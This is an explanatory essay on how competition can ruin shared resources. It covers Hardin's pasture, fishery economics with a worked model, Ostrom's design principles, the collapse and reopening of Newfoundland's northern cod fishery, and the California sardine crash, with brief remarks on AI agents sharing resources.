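# What disputed collapses of fisheries, forests and island societies teach about competing AI agents

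## How competition can ruin a shared resource

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people from using, and where whatever one user takes leaves less for the others. Sea fish, groundwater, forests and open pasture are the usual examples. Since the late 1960s, many textbooks have taught that people who compete for such a resource will eventually destroy it. Popular writers have illustrated the lesson with emptied fishing grounds, vanished forests and islands whose inhabitants cut down their last trees.

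Researchers now dispute many of those illustrations. The traditional account of a case blames the resource's users for overexploiting it. A revisionist account is a later explanation that attributes the damage to something else (such as a change in climate, introduced animals, colonial violence or bad scientific advice) or denies that there was much damage. The dispute is relevant to AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction, because they may come to share resources too. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gives pools of computing power and energy reserves as examples.

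### Hardin's pasture

The phrase "tragedy of the commons" comes from the American biologist Garrett Hardin. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) is mainly about human population growth, but Hardin became famous for its scenario of a pasture open to all, which he took from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. Each herdsman decides how many cattle to keep. A herdsman who adds an animal receives all the money from its sale, a gain Hardin put at nearly +1. The extra grazing also does harm, but all the herdsmen share it, so the owner bears only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore gains by adding another animal, and they all keep doing so until the pasture fails.

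Hardin allowed that such a pasture might do well for centuries, as long as war, poaching and disease kept herds small. The trouble starts when the herds grow. He saw the same logic in ocean fishing, crowded national parks and pollution, where each user puts something harmful in instead of taking something good out. He thought appeals to conscience would not help, but private property would, as would rules with penalties, which he called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

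Hardin's argument depends on assumptions as well as arithmetic. *The Tragedy of the Commons: Twenty-Two Years Later* (Feeny et al., 1990) identifies four: anyone may enter, nothing restrains what an individual does, demand exceeds what the resource can supply, and the users cannot change the rules. Real commons often fail to match all four. Medieval English pastures, the obvious model for Hardin's example, were usually open only to certain villagers, and villages often limited the number of animals each owner could graze, a practice called "stinting". Hardin later narrowed his prediction of ruin to an "unmanaged commons" in an article for Econlib, an economics reference site.

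A second gap in Hardin's calculation, which gets less attention, is that it includes the cattle but not the grass. It explains why each herdsman adds an animal, but not how far the pasture declines or whether the decline stops short of ruin. Economists who studied fishing had already worked on those questions.

### The fishery economists

In 1951 the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon went to Prince Edward Island to survey its fishing industry for a government board. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, used his papers and letters to trace what came of the trip. Gordon found that catches, especially of lobster, had not risen for years, even though there were many more traps and fishermen. Too many people were splitting the same catch, and they were poor.

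In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) explained what happens to a fishery under open access, where anyone may take from the resource and no rule limits how much. A newcomer looks at what the average boat earns but does not count the fish that the extra boat takes out of everyone else's nets. So boats keep joining until the average boat barely covers its costs. By then the fishery has lost its rent, the surplus of what the catch sells for over what it costs to land. Gordon treated most talk of "depletion" and "overexploitation" at sea as a symptom of this missing rent.

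Gordon's 1954 argument was about wasted labour and gear, and the fish were almost incidental to it. In his equations the stock (the amount of a renewable resource that exists at a given time) fell in a straight line as the catch rose, and a bigger fleet always landed more fish. The biologist Milner Schaefer objected that this left out how fish populations regulate themselves. In 1957 he added a logistic growth curve, on which a population grows slowly when it is very small or nearly fills its habitat, and fastest in between. With that change, a very large fleet lands fewer fish than a moderate one. Economists call the result the Gordon–Schaefer model, and many of them credit Gordon with joining the biology to the economics, but Parent and colleagues show that Schaefer did it.

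### A worked example

A hypothetical bay can hold 100 units of fish, and a stock of size S grows by 0.4S(1 − S/100) units a year. Growth is greatest at S = 50, at 0.4 × 50 × 0.5 = 10 units a year. This is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest that natural growth can replace every year.

Fish sell at 1 per unit. They are easier to find when there are more of them, so suppose that landing one unit costs 20/S. At a stock of 60 the cost is a third of the price. At 20 it equals the price, and fishing stops paying. If the boats take exactly what grows each year, the stock stays where it is, and yearly profit is the catch times the margin on each unit:

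0.4S(1 − S/100) × (1 − 20/S) = 0.4(S − 20)(1 − S/100)

Yearly profit is highest when the stock is 60, halfway between 20 and 100. So a sole owner who cares equally about every year keeps the stock at that level, lands 9.6 a year, spends 3.2 and makes a profit of 6.4. The owner keeps more fish in the water than would give the maximum sustainable yield, because fish are cheaper to catch when they are plentiful.

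If four owners split that fleet equally, each earns 1.6. If one of them then doubles its boats, the stock settles at 50. The expanding owner's profit rises to 2.4 and each of the others' falls to 1.2, so the group loses 0.4 in total even though the expanding owner gains 0.8. Hardin's herdsman has the same incentive, but this model also includes how the resource responds. All four owners have this reason to expand, and they stop only when none could gain by changing its own fleet while the others keep theirs the same (a Nash equilibrium). With four owners, this happens at a stock of 36. Under open access, where anyone can join, newcomers arrive as long as any profit remains, and the stock falls to 20.

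| Who fishes | Stock | Yearly catch | Yearly cost | Yearly profit of all users together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole owner | 60 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Two rivals | 46.7 | 10.0 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Four rivals | 36 | 9.2 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Ten rivals | 27.3 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| Open access | 20 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0 |

Two rivals land slightly more fish than the sole owner does, so a rising catch doesn't prove that the fishery is healthy. The open-access fleet costs twice as much to run as the owner's and lands a third less. In *One-player game*, a set of lecture slides on the same model, Lindroos derives a formula for the size of each fleet, and the open-access fleet is always exactly twice as large as the owner's, whatever numbers are used.

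Overuse is harvesting that leaves users worse off than restraint would, even if the resource survives. By that standard, every row below the first shows overuse. Collapse is much more severe, because the stock, or the society that depends on it, falls to a small fraction of its former size. A stock of 36 has not collapsed. Even at a stock of 20, the bay keeps yielding 6.4 units a year indefinitely, and the people fishing it are badly off but not facing ruin.

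The cost of harvesting largely determines which of the two occurs. Suppose better engines and nets lower the break-even stock from 20 to 5. Under open access, the stock then falls to 5 and the yearly catch to 1.9. A sole owner with the same equipment would keep the stock at 52.5 and earn 9.0 a year, up from 6.4. A rise in the price of fish has the same effect, because the break-even stock depends on cost relative to price. In the equation, a stock of 5 recovers fully if fishing stops, but real populations do not always do so.

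### Why patient rivals can hold back

The four owners in the example respond only to each other's present fleets. Rivals who expect to meet again next year can also promise restraint and threaten to abandon it if anyone cheats. In *Fishing as a Supergame*, Hannesson (1997) worked out how many rivals such a threat can keep cooperating. A supergame is the same game repeated without end. In his model, identical fleets share a stock and agree on how much to leave behind each season. If one cheats, the others find out after a season, and from then on everybody fishes the stock down to the break-even point every year.

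Whether the threat works depends on the discount rate, which measures how much less a decision-maker values future gains than present ones. In Hannesson's set-up, boats fish the stock down within a season and the fish regrow before the next, which is slightly different timing from the worked example. At a discount rate of 11%, a profit of 1 next year counts as 0.9 now. If the bay from the worked example, with its break-even point at 20, is analysed this way, the best joint plan is to leave 50 units. These grow to 60, and the fleets take 10 and together earn 6.35 after costs.

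A cheat who keeps fishing after the others stop takes the stock from 50 down to 20, for a one-time extra gain of 11.67. Everyone then fishes to the break-even point, and the whole group earns only 0.85 a year, a yearly loss of 5.5. With four fleets, the cheat bears a quarter of that loss, or 1.38 a year. Discounted at 11%, those losses are worth 12.4 today, more than the gain from cheating, so the agreement holds. With five fleets, each one's share is only 1.10 a year, worth 9.9 today, which is less than the gain, so the agreement fails.

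In Hannesson's calculations, the number of rivals that can cooperate is sensitive to the conditions assumed. For a slower-growing stock that is cheap to fish, only two rivals can cooperate at a discount rate of 11%, three at 5% and fifteen at 1%. Costlier fishing raises the number because overfishing the stock then brings in less. Faster growth also raises it because there is more to lose. Differences between the rivals do the most harm. If one fleet can fish somewhat more cheaply than the rest, the number soon drops to little more than two. Hannesson concluded that a handful of countries sharing fish inside their 200-mile zones had a fair chance of cooperating, though less of one if their costs differed. He was much more pessimistic about the high seas, where a boat owner can sail under any convenient flag.

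Patience can partly replace rules when the group is small, its members are alike and cheating is soon discovered, but impatient users draw the resource down. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested language-model agents on a shared resource based on the Gordon–Schaefer fishery model. They found that when the resource was scarce, the agents drew it down much as impatient users would.

### When an owner would rather have the money

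Having a single owner usually helps, but an owner who discounts future profits heavily enough will still run down the stock. Suppose the sole owner of the bay is holding the stock at 50. Selling one extra unit brings in 0.6 now and lowers the profit of every later year by 0.08. The sale is worth making if 0.6 could earn more than 0.08 a year elsewhere, which means at any discount rate above about 13%. At a rate of about 43%, the owner would settle at 36, the same level that four competitors leave, so the stock level alone may not show whether the cause is competition or an impatient owner.

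Feeny and colleagues report an extreme example of this that the mathematician Colin Clark gave in 1973. The Antarctic blue whale population can sustain a yield of perhaps 5% a year at most. An owner with a discount rate above 5% might do better to kill all the whales, sell them and invest the money, even with exclusive and perfectly enforceable rights to the whole stock. Feeny and colleagues also describe a redwood that costs $1 to plant and is worth $14,000 when it matures, possibly 2,000 years later. The return is below 0.5% a year, so no investor would plant it.

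Later economists qualified this result. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, assumed that the benefit from a harvest is not proportional to its size, and found that a high interest rate makes extinction the best plan only when the stock is small to begin with. Sinn (1982) added a postulate of Gordon's to a well-known model in which slow-growing species should die out, and found that even a species with very low growth potential should survive. In the worked example, the owner of the bay would not fish the stock below 20 at any discount rate, because below that point each fish costs more to catch than it sells for. Clark's conclusion holds only for a slow-growing species that is still worth harvesting when it is rare. Whales and old trees may fit that description, but small shoaling fish that breed fast are less likely to.

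### Open access and the three kinds of property

The example so far has no rules. An institution is a set of rules that people or agents follow, together with some way of enforcing them. The most basic rules about a resource determine who may use it. Feeny and colleagues distinguish four arrangements. Under open access, there are no rules about who may use the resource. Under private property, a person or company may exclude others. Under state property, the government decides who may use the resource and how much they may take. Under common property, a defined group owns the resource, sets rules for its own members and usually keeps outsiders away.

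The term "common property" has caused confusion because economists, including Gordon in his title, long used it for what is really open access. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop objected in 1975 that their colleagues had reduced a range of working institutions to the maxim that everybody's property is nobody's property. Karpoff (2021) makes a related complaint about Hardin, who blamed overuse on free choice in a finite world, whereas Gordon and the economists after him had blamed it on the lack of exclusive rights. On that view, a crowded pasture restricted to members differs from one that anyone can use.

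State, private and common property can each fail to protect a resource. In 1957, to curb deforestation, Nepal nationalised its forests, many of which villages had managed in common. The state could not guard them, so villagers who had lost control of their woods took what they could before others did, and deforestation sped up. American law long treated oil as private property only once it surfaced, when it belonged to the owner of the land where it came up. Neighbours above a single pool therefore raced to pump it out and left much of it unrecovered. Common property also fails, often because a stronger group seizes the resource. Feeny and colleagues also note that in many cases open access was itself a recent creation. In parts of Africa, on Pacific islands and along the salmon rivers of north-western North America, colonial rule broke up older systems of tenure before the resources were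 depleted.

### Ostrom's design principles

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, asked why some groups keep a shared resource going for generations when others do not. She collected detailed case studies by other scholars and examined each using the same set of variables. From the systems that had lasted, she drew eight features, which she called design principles. The Spanish and Philippine examples below are hers, and the rest come from Feeny and colleagues.

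1. The boundaries are clear, so that everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. At James Bay in Canada, Amerindian communities' management of their hunting and fishing lands broke down when outsiders moved in, and recovered when the communities could exclude them again.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who gain more pay more. Landowners in one village in Andhra Pradesh, in India, pay for the men who share out the irrigation water according to the area each landowner irrigates.
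3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them. At Alanya in Turkey only half of the licensed fishermen belonged to the local cooperative, but all of them took part in devising a rota for the best fishing sites, with lots to decide who starts where.
4. Somebody keeps watch, and answers to the users. Japanese villages posted guards on their common forests and meadows, against their own members as well as strangers.
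5. Penalties start small and grow. The same villages had written scales of fines.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Farmers around Valencia in Spain bring quarrels over irrigation water to a court of their own elected officials, which meets weekly outside the cathedral.
7. The government accepts the group's right to organise. Japanese fishing cooperatives hold exclusive rights to their coastal waters under national law.
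8. Where the resource is part of something larger, small groups sit inside bigger ones. Irrigation societies in the northern Philippines formed a federation to maintain a dam that they all relied on.

Several of these principles match Hannesson's conditions. Boundaries limit the number of rivals, and monitoring detects cheating sooner. Fines deter cheating, as the threat of ruining the stock does in his account, but they do far less harm to everyone else. The principles add a way for people to agree on the rules and revise them.

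Ostrom's list of principles has limits. Agrawal (2002), in *Common Resources and Institutional Sustainability*, compared it with two similar attempts, including Robert Wade's, which drew 14 conditions from a study of 31 Indian villages. Across the literature, Agrawal counted perhaps 35 factors that someone had called critical, but found no accepted theory for ranking them. Scholars who write up a single case tend to choose a success. The same rule can also work in one setting and fail in another. Ostrom's principles are best read as a careful description of arrangements that survived. Later researchers tested the principles across many more cases.

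### Four questions for every case

A story in which rivals ruin what they share makes several claims at once, and they can come apart.

Catches alone are poor evidence of whether a resource has declined. In the table, the two rivals land more than the sole owner from a smaller stock. The size of the decline also matters, since a fall from 60 to 36 is overuse and a fall to 5 is a collapse of the stock.

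A stock can fall as far without competition as with it. The careful sole owner kept 60 units in the water. If the growth rate drops from 0.4 to 0.2, perhaps because the sea has warmed, and the owner keeps the same fleet, the stock falls to 20, the same level open access would have produced. An observer who saw only the 20 could not tell whether competition had caused it.

The loss of a resource is not enough alone to show whether people suffered as a result. Clark's whale owner wipes out the whales and ends up richer. A village that clears its forest for fields may eat better than before, or may starve twenty years later.

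Cases of shared resources differ in whether institutions were absent, failing or working. A decline where nobody had any rules is evidence for Hardin. Nepal's forests after 1957 had an owner and a law but still shrank, so their institutions were failing. A stock that held up under heavy demand suggests that somebody enforced a rule, though demand may have been lighter, or the stock quicker to grow, than it seemed.

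## The collapse of Newfoundland's northern cod

Northern cod is a stock of Atlantic cod off southern Labrador and the east coast of Newfoundland. Europeans began fishing it around 1500, and for most of the next five centuries they took less than 250,000 tonnes a year, according to *Who Took the Fish from the Goddamn Water?*, an article on the Newfoundland news site The Independent. In the early 1990s the stock collapsed and Canada closed the fishery. The traditional account blames fleets that caught too much. But by the time of the collapse the Canadian government had controlled most of the fishing for 15 years, and some scientists think that cold water and hunger killed many of the fish.

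### From foreign trawlers to the moratorium

After the Second World War, shipyards began building factory-freezer trawlers, which could catch, process and freeze fish at sea for months at a time. By the early 1960s more than a thousand trawlers, many of them foreign, were working the north-west Atlantic. Catches of northern cod peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), a report by the federal regulator, Fisheries and Oceans Canada. The biologists Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers later estimated that fleets took as much northern cod between 1960 and 1975 as in the 250 years after 1500. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992*, the total weight of catchable cod fell 82% in the 15 years to 1977.

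At the start of 1977, Canada took control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of its shores. Canadian boats replaced foreign ones on most of the cod grounds. The number of fishers in Newfoundland rose from 15,000 in 1975 to 35,000 by 1980, and the number of fish-processing plants rose from 110 to 175. The federal government now set a total allowable catch each year and divided it among the fleets. *In cod we trust* (Forward, 2026) reports that the stock partly recovered during the 1980s and that the catch limit was 266,000 tonnes in 1988.

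The recovery did not last. On 2 July 1992 the fisheries minister, John Crosbie, banned commercial fishing for northern cod. The spawning stock, meaning the total weight of fish old enough to breed, had fallen by three-quarters in two years. The Independent puts it at 1.6 million tonnes in 1962 and between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes in 1992, a fall of more than 90%. Crosbie expected a two-year closure to be enough, but it lasted 32 years.

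Schrank and Roy (2013), in *The Newfoundland Fishery and Economy Twenty Years after the Northern Cod Moratorium*, write that the government first expected 9,000 fishermen and 10,000 plant workers to lose their jobs, and offered them $225 a week. The province eventually lost nearly 30,000 jobs in the largest layoff in Canadian history, and its population fell by 10% over the following decade.

The fishing industry did better than its workers. Crab and shrimp replaced cod, and by the time Schrank and Roy wrote, the province's catch was worth much more than before the ban. But shellfish need far less labour. A plant in Port Union employed about 1,000 people before 1992 and 200 when it reopened to process shrimp. Schrank and Roy wondered whether sentiment was the only reason for trying to bring cod back, though they acknowledged that warmer water might one day drive the shellfish away. In 2025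 the province sold $708 million of snow crab and $62 million of northern cod.

### Why the catch rate misled

Because cod in the sea can't be counted directly, the department's scientists in the 1980s relied heavily on the catch rates of commercial boats, meaning the amount of fish a boat landed per hour or day of fishing. They assumed that the catch rate was proportional to the stock, so that if half the fish disappeared, an hour's trawling would bring in half as much. The Gordon–Schaefer model includes the same assumption.

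For cod the assumption was badly wrong. Cod gather in dense schools, and trawler crews used sonar and experience to find them rather than towing their nets at random. Suppose a trawler tows for 10 hours on each school it finds and catches a tonne an hour. With 100 schools in the area, it needs an hour to find one, so it lands 10 tonnes in 11 hours, or 0.91 tonnes an hour. When only 50 schools remain, the search takes two hours and the rate drops to 0.83. Half the fish are gone, but the catch rate has fallen by only 8%. If the number of schools halves again while better sonar halves the search time, the rate stays at 0.83 even though three-quarters of the fish are gone.

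An inflated estimate produces an inflated quota. Suppose managers want the boats to take 20% of the stock each year. They believe there are 1,000 units of fish, so they allow a catch of 200. If the true figure is 500, the boats are taking 40%. The stock shrinks, but the catch rate barely falls, so managers keep the same quota and the boats take a larger share of the remaining fish the following year.

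Dense schools also remove an economic limit on fishing. In the hypothetical bay described earlier, fish cost more to catch as they grow scarce, so boats stop fishing at a stock of 20. A trawler that can always find a school keeps making money even when the stock is far below that level.

There were other errors. In *The Newfoundland Cod Stock Collapse*, Mason lists false catch reports, fish that crews sold off the books, and cod caught accidentally by boats fishing for other species. All of these meant more cod were dying than the scientists had allowed for. A mathematical fault in the department's model also grew worse over the years.

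### Warnings, reviews and quotas

Inshore fishers noticed the trouble first. They worked near the coast in small boats, mostly with fixed gear, and in the early 1980s their fish were getting smaller and their catches were shrinking, while the offshore fleet landed more each year. Fixed gear cannot follow the fish as a trawler can, so inshore catches were probably a better guide to the size of the stock, but officials gave them little weight.

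The Newfoundland Inshore Fisheries Association therefore paid for its own study, which suggested that the department was overestimating the remaining cod by more than 100%. According to a Memorial University chronology, a federal task group published a second review, the Alverson report, in November 1987, though Mason credits this one to the association too. It found that fishing was killing more cod than the department believed, including many of the young fish that the department was counting on to breed. The government then appointed a panel under Leslie Harris to examine the quality of the science. The panel issued an interim report in May 1989 and a final one in March 1990.

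By 1989 the department's scientists accepted that they had been wrong and recommended cutting the quota by about half, but the government set it much higher. Ministers had already set quotas above the scientists' advice several times in the 1980s. Politics also affected the advice itself, because officials pressed the scientists for high estimates.

The pressure had local causes. To create jobs, the province had encouraged new processing plants, which depended on draggers, the larger Canadian boats that tow nets along the bottom. Inshore fishers wanted fewer draggers, but many of their wives worked in the plants. Dragger crews said, "If the draggers go, the plants go." The provincial government pressed Ottawa for bigger quotas, and inshore fishers sometimes did too because they wanted a larger share. In 1983, a federal commission set out to examine every aspect of the Newfoundland fishery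 but did not study the fish.

### Fishing, cold water or hunger

The day before the ban, Crosbie told a furious crowd in the village of Bay Bulls that he "didn't take the fish from the goddamn water". His official explanation was "ecological factors". Schrank and Roy note that this explanation was convenient for the department, which set the quotas and so would have been largely to blame for overfishing.

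In *What can be learned from the collapse of a renewable resource?* (1994), Hutchings and Myers answered that only fishing could explain the collapse. They found that decades of heavy fishing had removed the older fish, leaving fewer age groups to breed and fewer fish in each. They found no good evidence that the environment had reduced cod survival. The cod had lived through the 1800s, when the water was at times colder than around 1990.

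In *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman later tested whether the environment might have caused the damage by leaving too few young fish alive to replace the adults. They examined six Canadian cod populations that had collapsed by 1993. The generations that should have been breeding at the time of the collapse had started out as numerous as earlier ones. The researchers calculated that they would almost certainly have detected an overall drop of 20%.

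This result doesn't rule out that adult cod died of cold or hunger, the part of the revisionist account with the strongest evidence. The early 1990s fell in the coldest period off Newfoundland in seven decades. Capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, collapsed in 1991. Grenadier, American plaice and other species that few boats fished for also declined sharply, and it is hard to see how cod fishing could have caused that. In July 1993, after the moratorium had kept fishing low for a year, the department reported that more than 60% of the cod were dying each year.

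Fisheries and Oceans Canada now estimates that the cod's natural death rate rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992–94. These are continuous rates, so at 0.4 natural causes alone would kill about a third of the adult fish in a year, and at 2.5 they would kill 92%.

Much of the disagreement is about how scientists arrive at such numbers. They use surveys to estimate roughly how many fish disappear from one year to the next, then attribute some of the loss to fishing, using catch records, and the rest to nature. Cod that crews dumped overboard or sold illegally can therefore appear as natural deaths. The department's current model partly accounts for unreported catches, but they remain a problem. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) acknowledges that some apparent natural deaths among younger cod may really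 be catches by recreational fishers. Still, the hidden catch would have to have been enormous to explain a rate of 2.5, and it would not explain what happened to species that few people fished.

Kenneth Drinkwater, a scientist at the department, proposed as a compromise in 2002 that overfishing was the main cause and the cold made it worse. He accepted that the water had been colder in the 1800s, but pointed out that the later cold lasted longer. The earlier stock also contained fish of many ages, so it could survive several bad years for young cod. Two of his colleagues, Halliday and Pinhorn, rejected the overfishing explanation in 2009 and attributed the collapse to a large change in the whole ecosystem, though they conceded that the historical death rates were poorly known. In 2019 George Rose and Carl Walters argued instead that the department had underestimated fishing and overestimated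 starvation.

Researchers widely agree that overfishing caused the decline before 1977. For the final crash, Drinkwater's explanation fits the most evidence. It accounts for the decline of species that were not targeted, and for why an earlier cold spell did no comparable harm. How much of the damage each cause did remains uncertain. In a 2021 study, Rebecca Schijns and colleagues modelled five centuries of catches and found that if managers had held catches to around 200,000 tonnes a year in the 1980s, fishers could still be taking that much today. That is only a quarter below the 1988 quota, so if the model is right, a fairly modest cut made early would have saved the fishery.

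### A collapse under state control

Before 1977, Newfoundland's cod fishery closely resembled Hardin's pasture. Almost any ship could fish almost anywhere off Newfoundland, each crew kept what it caught, and most of the stock disappeared.

The second decline differs because the state controlled access to most of the fishery. Mason quotes the sociologist Peter Sinclair, who wrote that after 1977 the fish "became state property". The federal government licensed the fishers, set the quota and divided it up. Open access survived only at the edge of the fishery, beyond the 200-mile limit, where foreign fleets often ignored their quotas. Mason treats those fleets as a contributing cause, but most of the later overfishing was Canadian and much of it was legal. He borrows the phrase "tragedy of state mismanagement" for this, though he thinks it leaves out the companies' profit motive.

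After 1977, some of the competition between fleets moved from the fishing grounds to lobbying the minister for quota. A fleet that won a bigger quota kept all the extra fish, while every fleet shared the harm to the stock. Hardin's herdsman has the same incentive to take more. But in the cod fishery, a minister could have refused the bigger quotas, and by 1989 had scientific advice to do so.

Probe International's *Unnatural Disaster* (2000), a polemic by a Canadian advocacy group, concludes that private or community owners with permanent, exclusive rights would very probably have prevented the collapse, because they would have had a stake in the future of the stock. They might also have resisted bad science sooner, as the inshore fishers tried to. But an owner who believes there are twice as many cod as there are will also catch too many, even if he wants the stock to last. Mason would instead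 give fishers and other local people a say in management. In Ostrom's terms, the users of the stock could not change the rules they fished under, and the people who monitored the stock were not accountable to them. The collapse is good evidence that state control can fail, but it is weak evidence about what would have worked, because Newfoundland tried neither remedy before 1992.

### Reopening the fishery

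Some fishing continued through the moratorium. A small inshore "stewardship" fishery operated from 2006 and in recent years landed around 12,000 tonnes a year. The department judged the stock against a limit below which it expected serious harm. In 2019 it set that limit at 851,000 tonnes of spawning cod, the average for the 1980s, according to Memorial University's *Management of the Northern Cod Fishery*. In 2018 the stock was at 37% of that limit.

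In October 2023 the department's scientists adopted a new model that started in 1954 instead of 1983 and included data on capelin. They also reset the limit to 40% of the spawning stock that would give the maximum sustainable yield. Northern cod moved from the "critical" zone to the "cautious" one, although estimates of the stock's size since 1983 had hardly changed. An official later told Parliament that the review had "essentially lowered the limit reference point" (openparliament.ca, 2024). The official argued that new evidence showed the stock could rebuild from a lower level than scientists had thought.

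On 26 June 2024 the minister, Diane Lebouthillier, ended the moratorium with a quota of 18,000 tonnes. That spring's assessment had found that the stock had less than a 50% chance of growing by 2027 at any level of catch, including zero. According to court documents described in a statement by the fishers' union, FFAW-Unifor's *Federal Fisheries Minister Chose to Re-Open Northern Cod Commercial Fishery* (2024), her officials had recommended keeping the stewardship fishery at 13,000 tonnes. She chose the largest of three options. National Fisherman's *Minister ignored DFO advice by opening cod fishery* reports that political advisers in her office thought reopening would be "politically a victory". But the officials' briefing note also assured her that reopening would comply with the Fisheries Act (Saving Seafood, 2024).

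The union objected to the risk and to who would get the fish. The plan let offshore boats back into the fishery, despite an old federal commitment to reserve the first 115,000 tonnes for inshore boats and Indigenous groups. In October 2024 a federal court rejected the union's attempt to stop the reopening.

The quota rose to 38,000 tonnes in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026. The department now estimates the spawning stock at 449,000 tonnes for 2025 and 542,000 for 2026, with a 70% probability that the stock is in the "healthy" zone. Capelin have also become more plentiful but remain well below their pre-1991 numbers. The Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) gives a total harvest rate of 12%. Tyler Eddy, a fisheries scientist at Memorial University, told Forward that the usual international standard for sustainable fishing is about 20%.

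Conservation groups were less confident. Oceans North (2026) had asked the government to hold the total catch from all sources at the 2025 level of 42,867 tonnes, partly because nobody fully monitors recreational fishing. Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) puts the new total at more than 65,000 tonnes. For a catch of about that size, the department projects a 44% chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026, compared with 21% if there were no fishing. It also projects a 5% chance that a catch of that size will leave the stock back in the critical zone.

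Critics also say that much of the recovery is due to the new limit. The stock would still be critical under the old limit, which the factsheet *Moving the Benchmark Won’t Rebuild Northern Cod* puts at about 790,000 tonnes. The department partly agrees. Its limit depends on how productive the stock is, so when more cod die of natural causes, the model lowers the limit and the same number of fish looks healthier. Between the 2024 and 2026 assessments, the estimated spawning stock rose by 58%, but its ratio to the limit rose by 84%.

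The estimates themselves are still unstable. Two years apart, the department gave these figures for the spawning stock:

| Year | Estimate made in 2024 (tonnes) | Estimate made in 2026 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 462,000 | 284,000 |
| 2023 | 425,000 | 291,000 |
| 2024 | 342,000 | 338,000 |

The stock was shrinking when the fishery reopened according to the earlier figures, but growing according to the later ones. Fishers have been returning fewer tags from marked cod than the scientists expected given the larger catches. Taken at face value, the missing tags imply lighter fishing, and so probably a larger stock. The scientists have left out tag data from 2020 onwards until they can explain the shortfall. The current model does at least use research surveys, which are not distorted by commercial crews' skill at finding schools, as the estimates of the 1980s were.

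VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in 'Healthy Zone,' Quotas Increased in 2J-3KL* (2026) reports that the fishers' union, which had gone to court over a quota of 18,000 tonnes, welcomed one of 59,000. The inshore fleet's share had dropped from about 84% in 2024 to 70%, but its tonnage had more than doubled. A minister can give every fleet more fish while the quota is rising, but if the stock declines, some fleets will have to accept less, which the government was unwilling to demand in 1989.

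## California sardines, Maine lobster and the part played by climate

Cold water may have contributed to the collapse of northern cod, and favourable water can also help a fishery succeed. The Pacific sardine once supported one of the largest fisheries in North America, but the catch fell by about 98% between the 1936–37 and 1952–53 seasons. The collapse became a standard warning about competition. Maine's lobster fishermen, who defend unofficial territories and throw back their best breeding animals, are a standard example of users who govern themselves well. The ocean was also changing in both cases.

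### The rise and fall of the sardine fishery

California's sardine fishery grew during the First World War, when demand for canned fish rose. Companies later found they could earn more by "reducing" sardines, which meant grinding them into meal for animal feed and pressing out the oil. Canned sardines had a limited market, but almost any quantity could go into meal. Boats along the coast landed more than 700,000 tonnes in the 1936–37 season.

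*The Fisherman's Problem* (1986), by the historian Arthur McEvoy, describes the dispute over limiting California's sardine catch. The problem in the title is the one Hardin's herdsmen face, since any sardines a crew left in the sea were left for its rivals. State biologists urged a limit of 200,000 to 300,000 tons a season. The industry opposed this, and federal fisheries scientists disputed the evidence that boats were harming the stock. When California restricted the processing of sardines into meal and oil, some companies moved their machinery onto ships anchored more than three miles offshore, where state law did not apply. The legislature never capped the total catch while the fishery was large.

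Catches were still around half a million tonnes in the 1944–45 season, then dropped to little more than 100,000 three years later. After a brief revival they fell below 15,000 in 1952–53. The fish disappeared first in the north, off British Columbia, Washington and Oregon, and a few years later off San Francisco. California banned fishing for sardines in 1967.

In the traditional account, unrestrained competition destroyed the stock. That account fits the sardine fishery better than it fits cod after 1977, because nobody set a quota for sardines. McEvoy's explanation included the changing ocean and the law as well as rivalry between boats. But we can't tell from catch records of one boom and one crash what would have happened to the sardines without fishing.

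### Fish scales in the seabed

A much longer record lies at the bottom of the Santa Barbara Basin, off southern California. The deep water there holds almost no oxygen, so few animals live in the mud and stir it up. Each year's sediment forms one light and one dark layer, and fish scales stay in the layer where they land. In *Reconstruction of the History of Pacific Sardine and Northern Anchovy Populations*, Baumgartner, Soutar and Ferreira-Bartrina (1992) used cores of this mud to estimate the size of the sardine stock from about AD 270 to 1970.

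They counted the scales in each slice of mud and worked out how many had fallen on a given area each year. To turn scales into fish, they compared the most recent layers with estimates of the stock from the 1930s to the 1960s. The best-fitting line was

stock in millions of tonnes = 0.767 × (scales per 1,000 cm² per year) + 0.416

Five scales therefore correspond to about 4.2 million tonnes of sardines, roughly the total in the mid-1930s, when the fishery was at its height, and one scale to about 1.2 million. Baumgartner and colleagues counted a collapse each time the record fell from five or more scales to one or fewer. They found nine collapses in 1,700 years, each following a recovery. The declines took 20 to 50 years, averaging 30, and nearly all of them came long before the first cannery. The decline that began in the 1940s looked much like the earlier ones.

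This is strong evidence that sardines can crash without industrial fishing. The details are less certain, because two of the cores, taken from different parts of the basin, shared only about 30% of their variation, and the dates may be wrong by 50 years around the year 1000. The team also warned that a crash resembling earlier ones could have had a new cause, and did not rule out fishing as a cause of the latest crash.

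The record is weakest when sardine numbers are low, which is when it matters most for judging the fishery. According to the formula, a layer with no scales could mean 400,000 tonnes of sardines or almost none. Baumgartner and colleagues assumed that fewer than 20,000 tonnes remained after 1964, half of one per cent of the stock in the mid-1930s. The scales can't show whether any natural crash went that low, so fishing might have turned an ordinary decline into an extreme one without changing what we see in the mud.

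### Whether fishing deepens a natural crash

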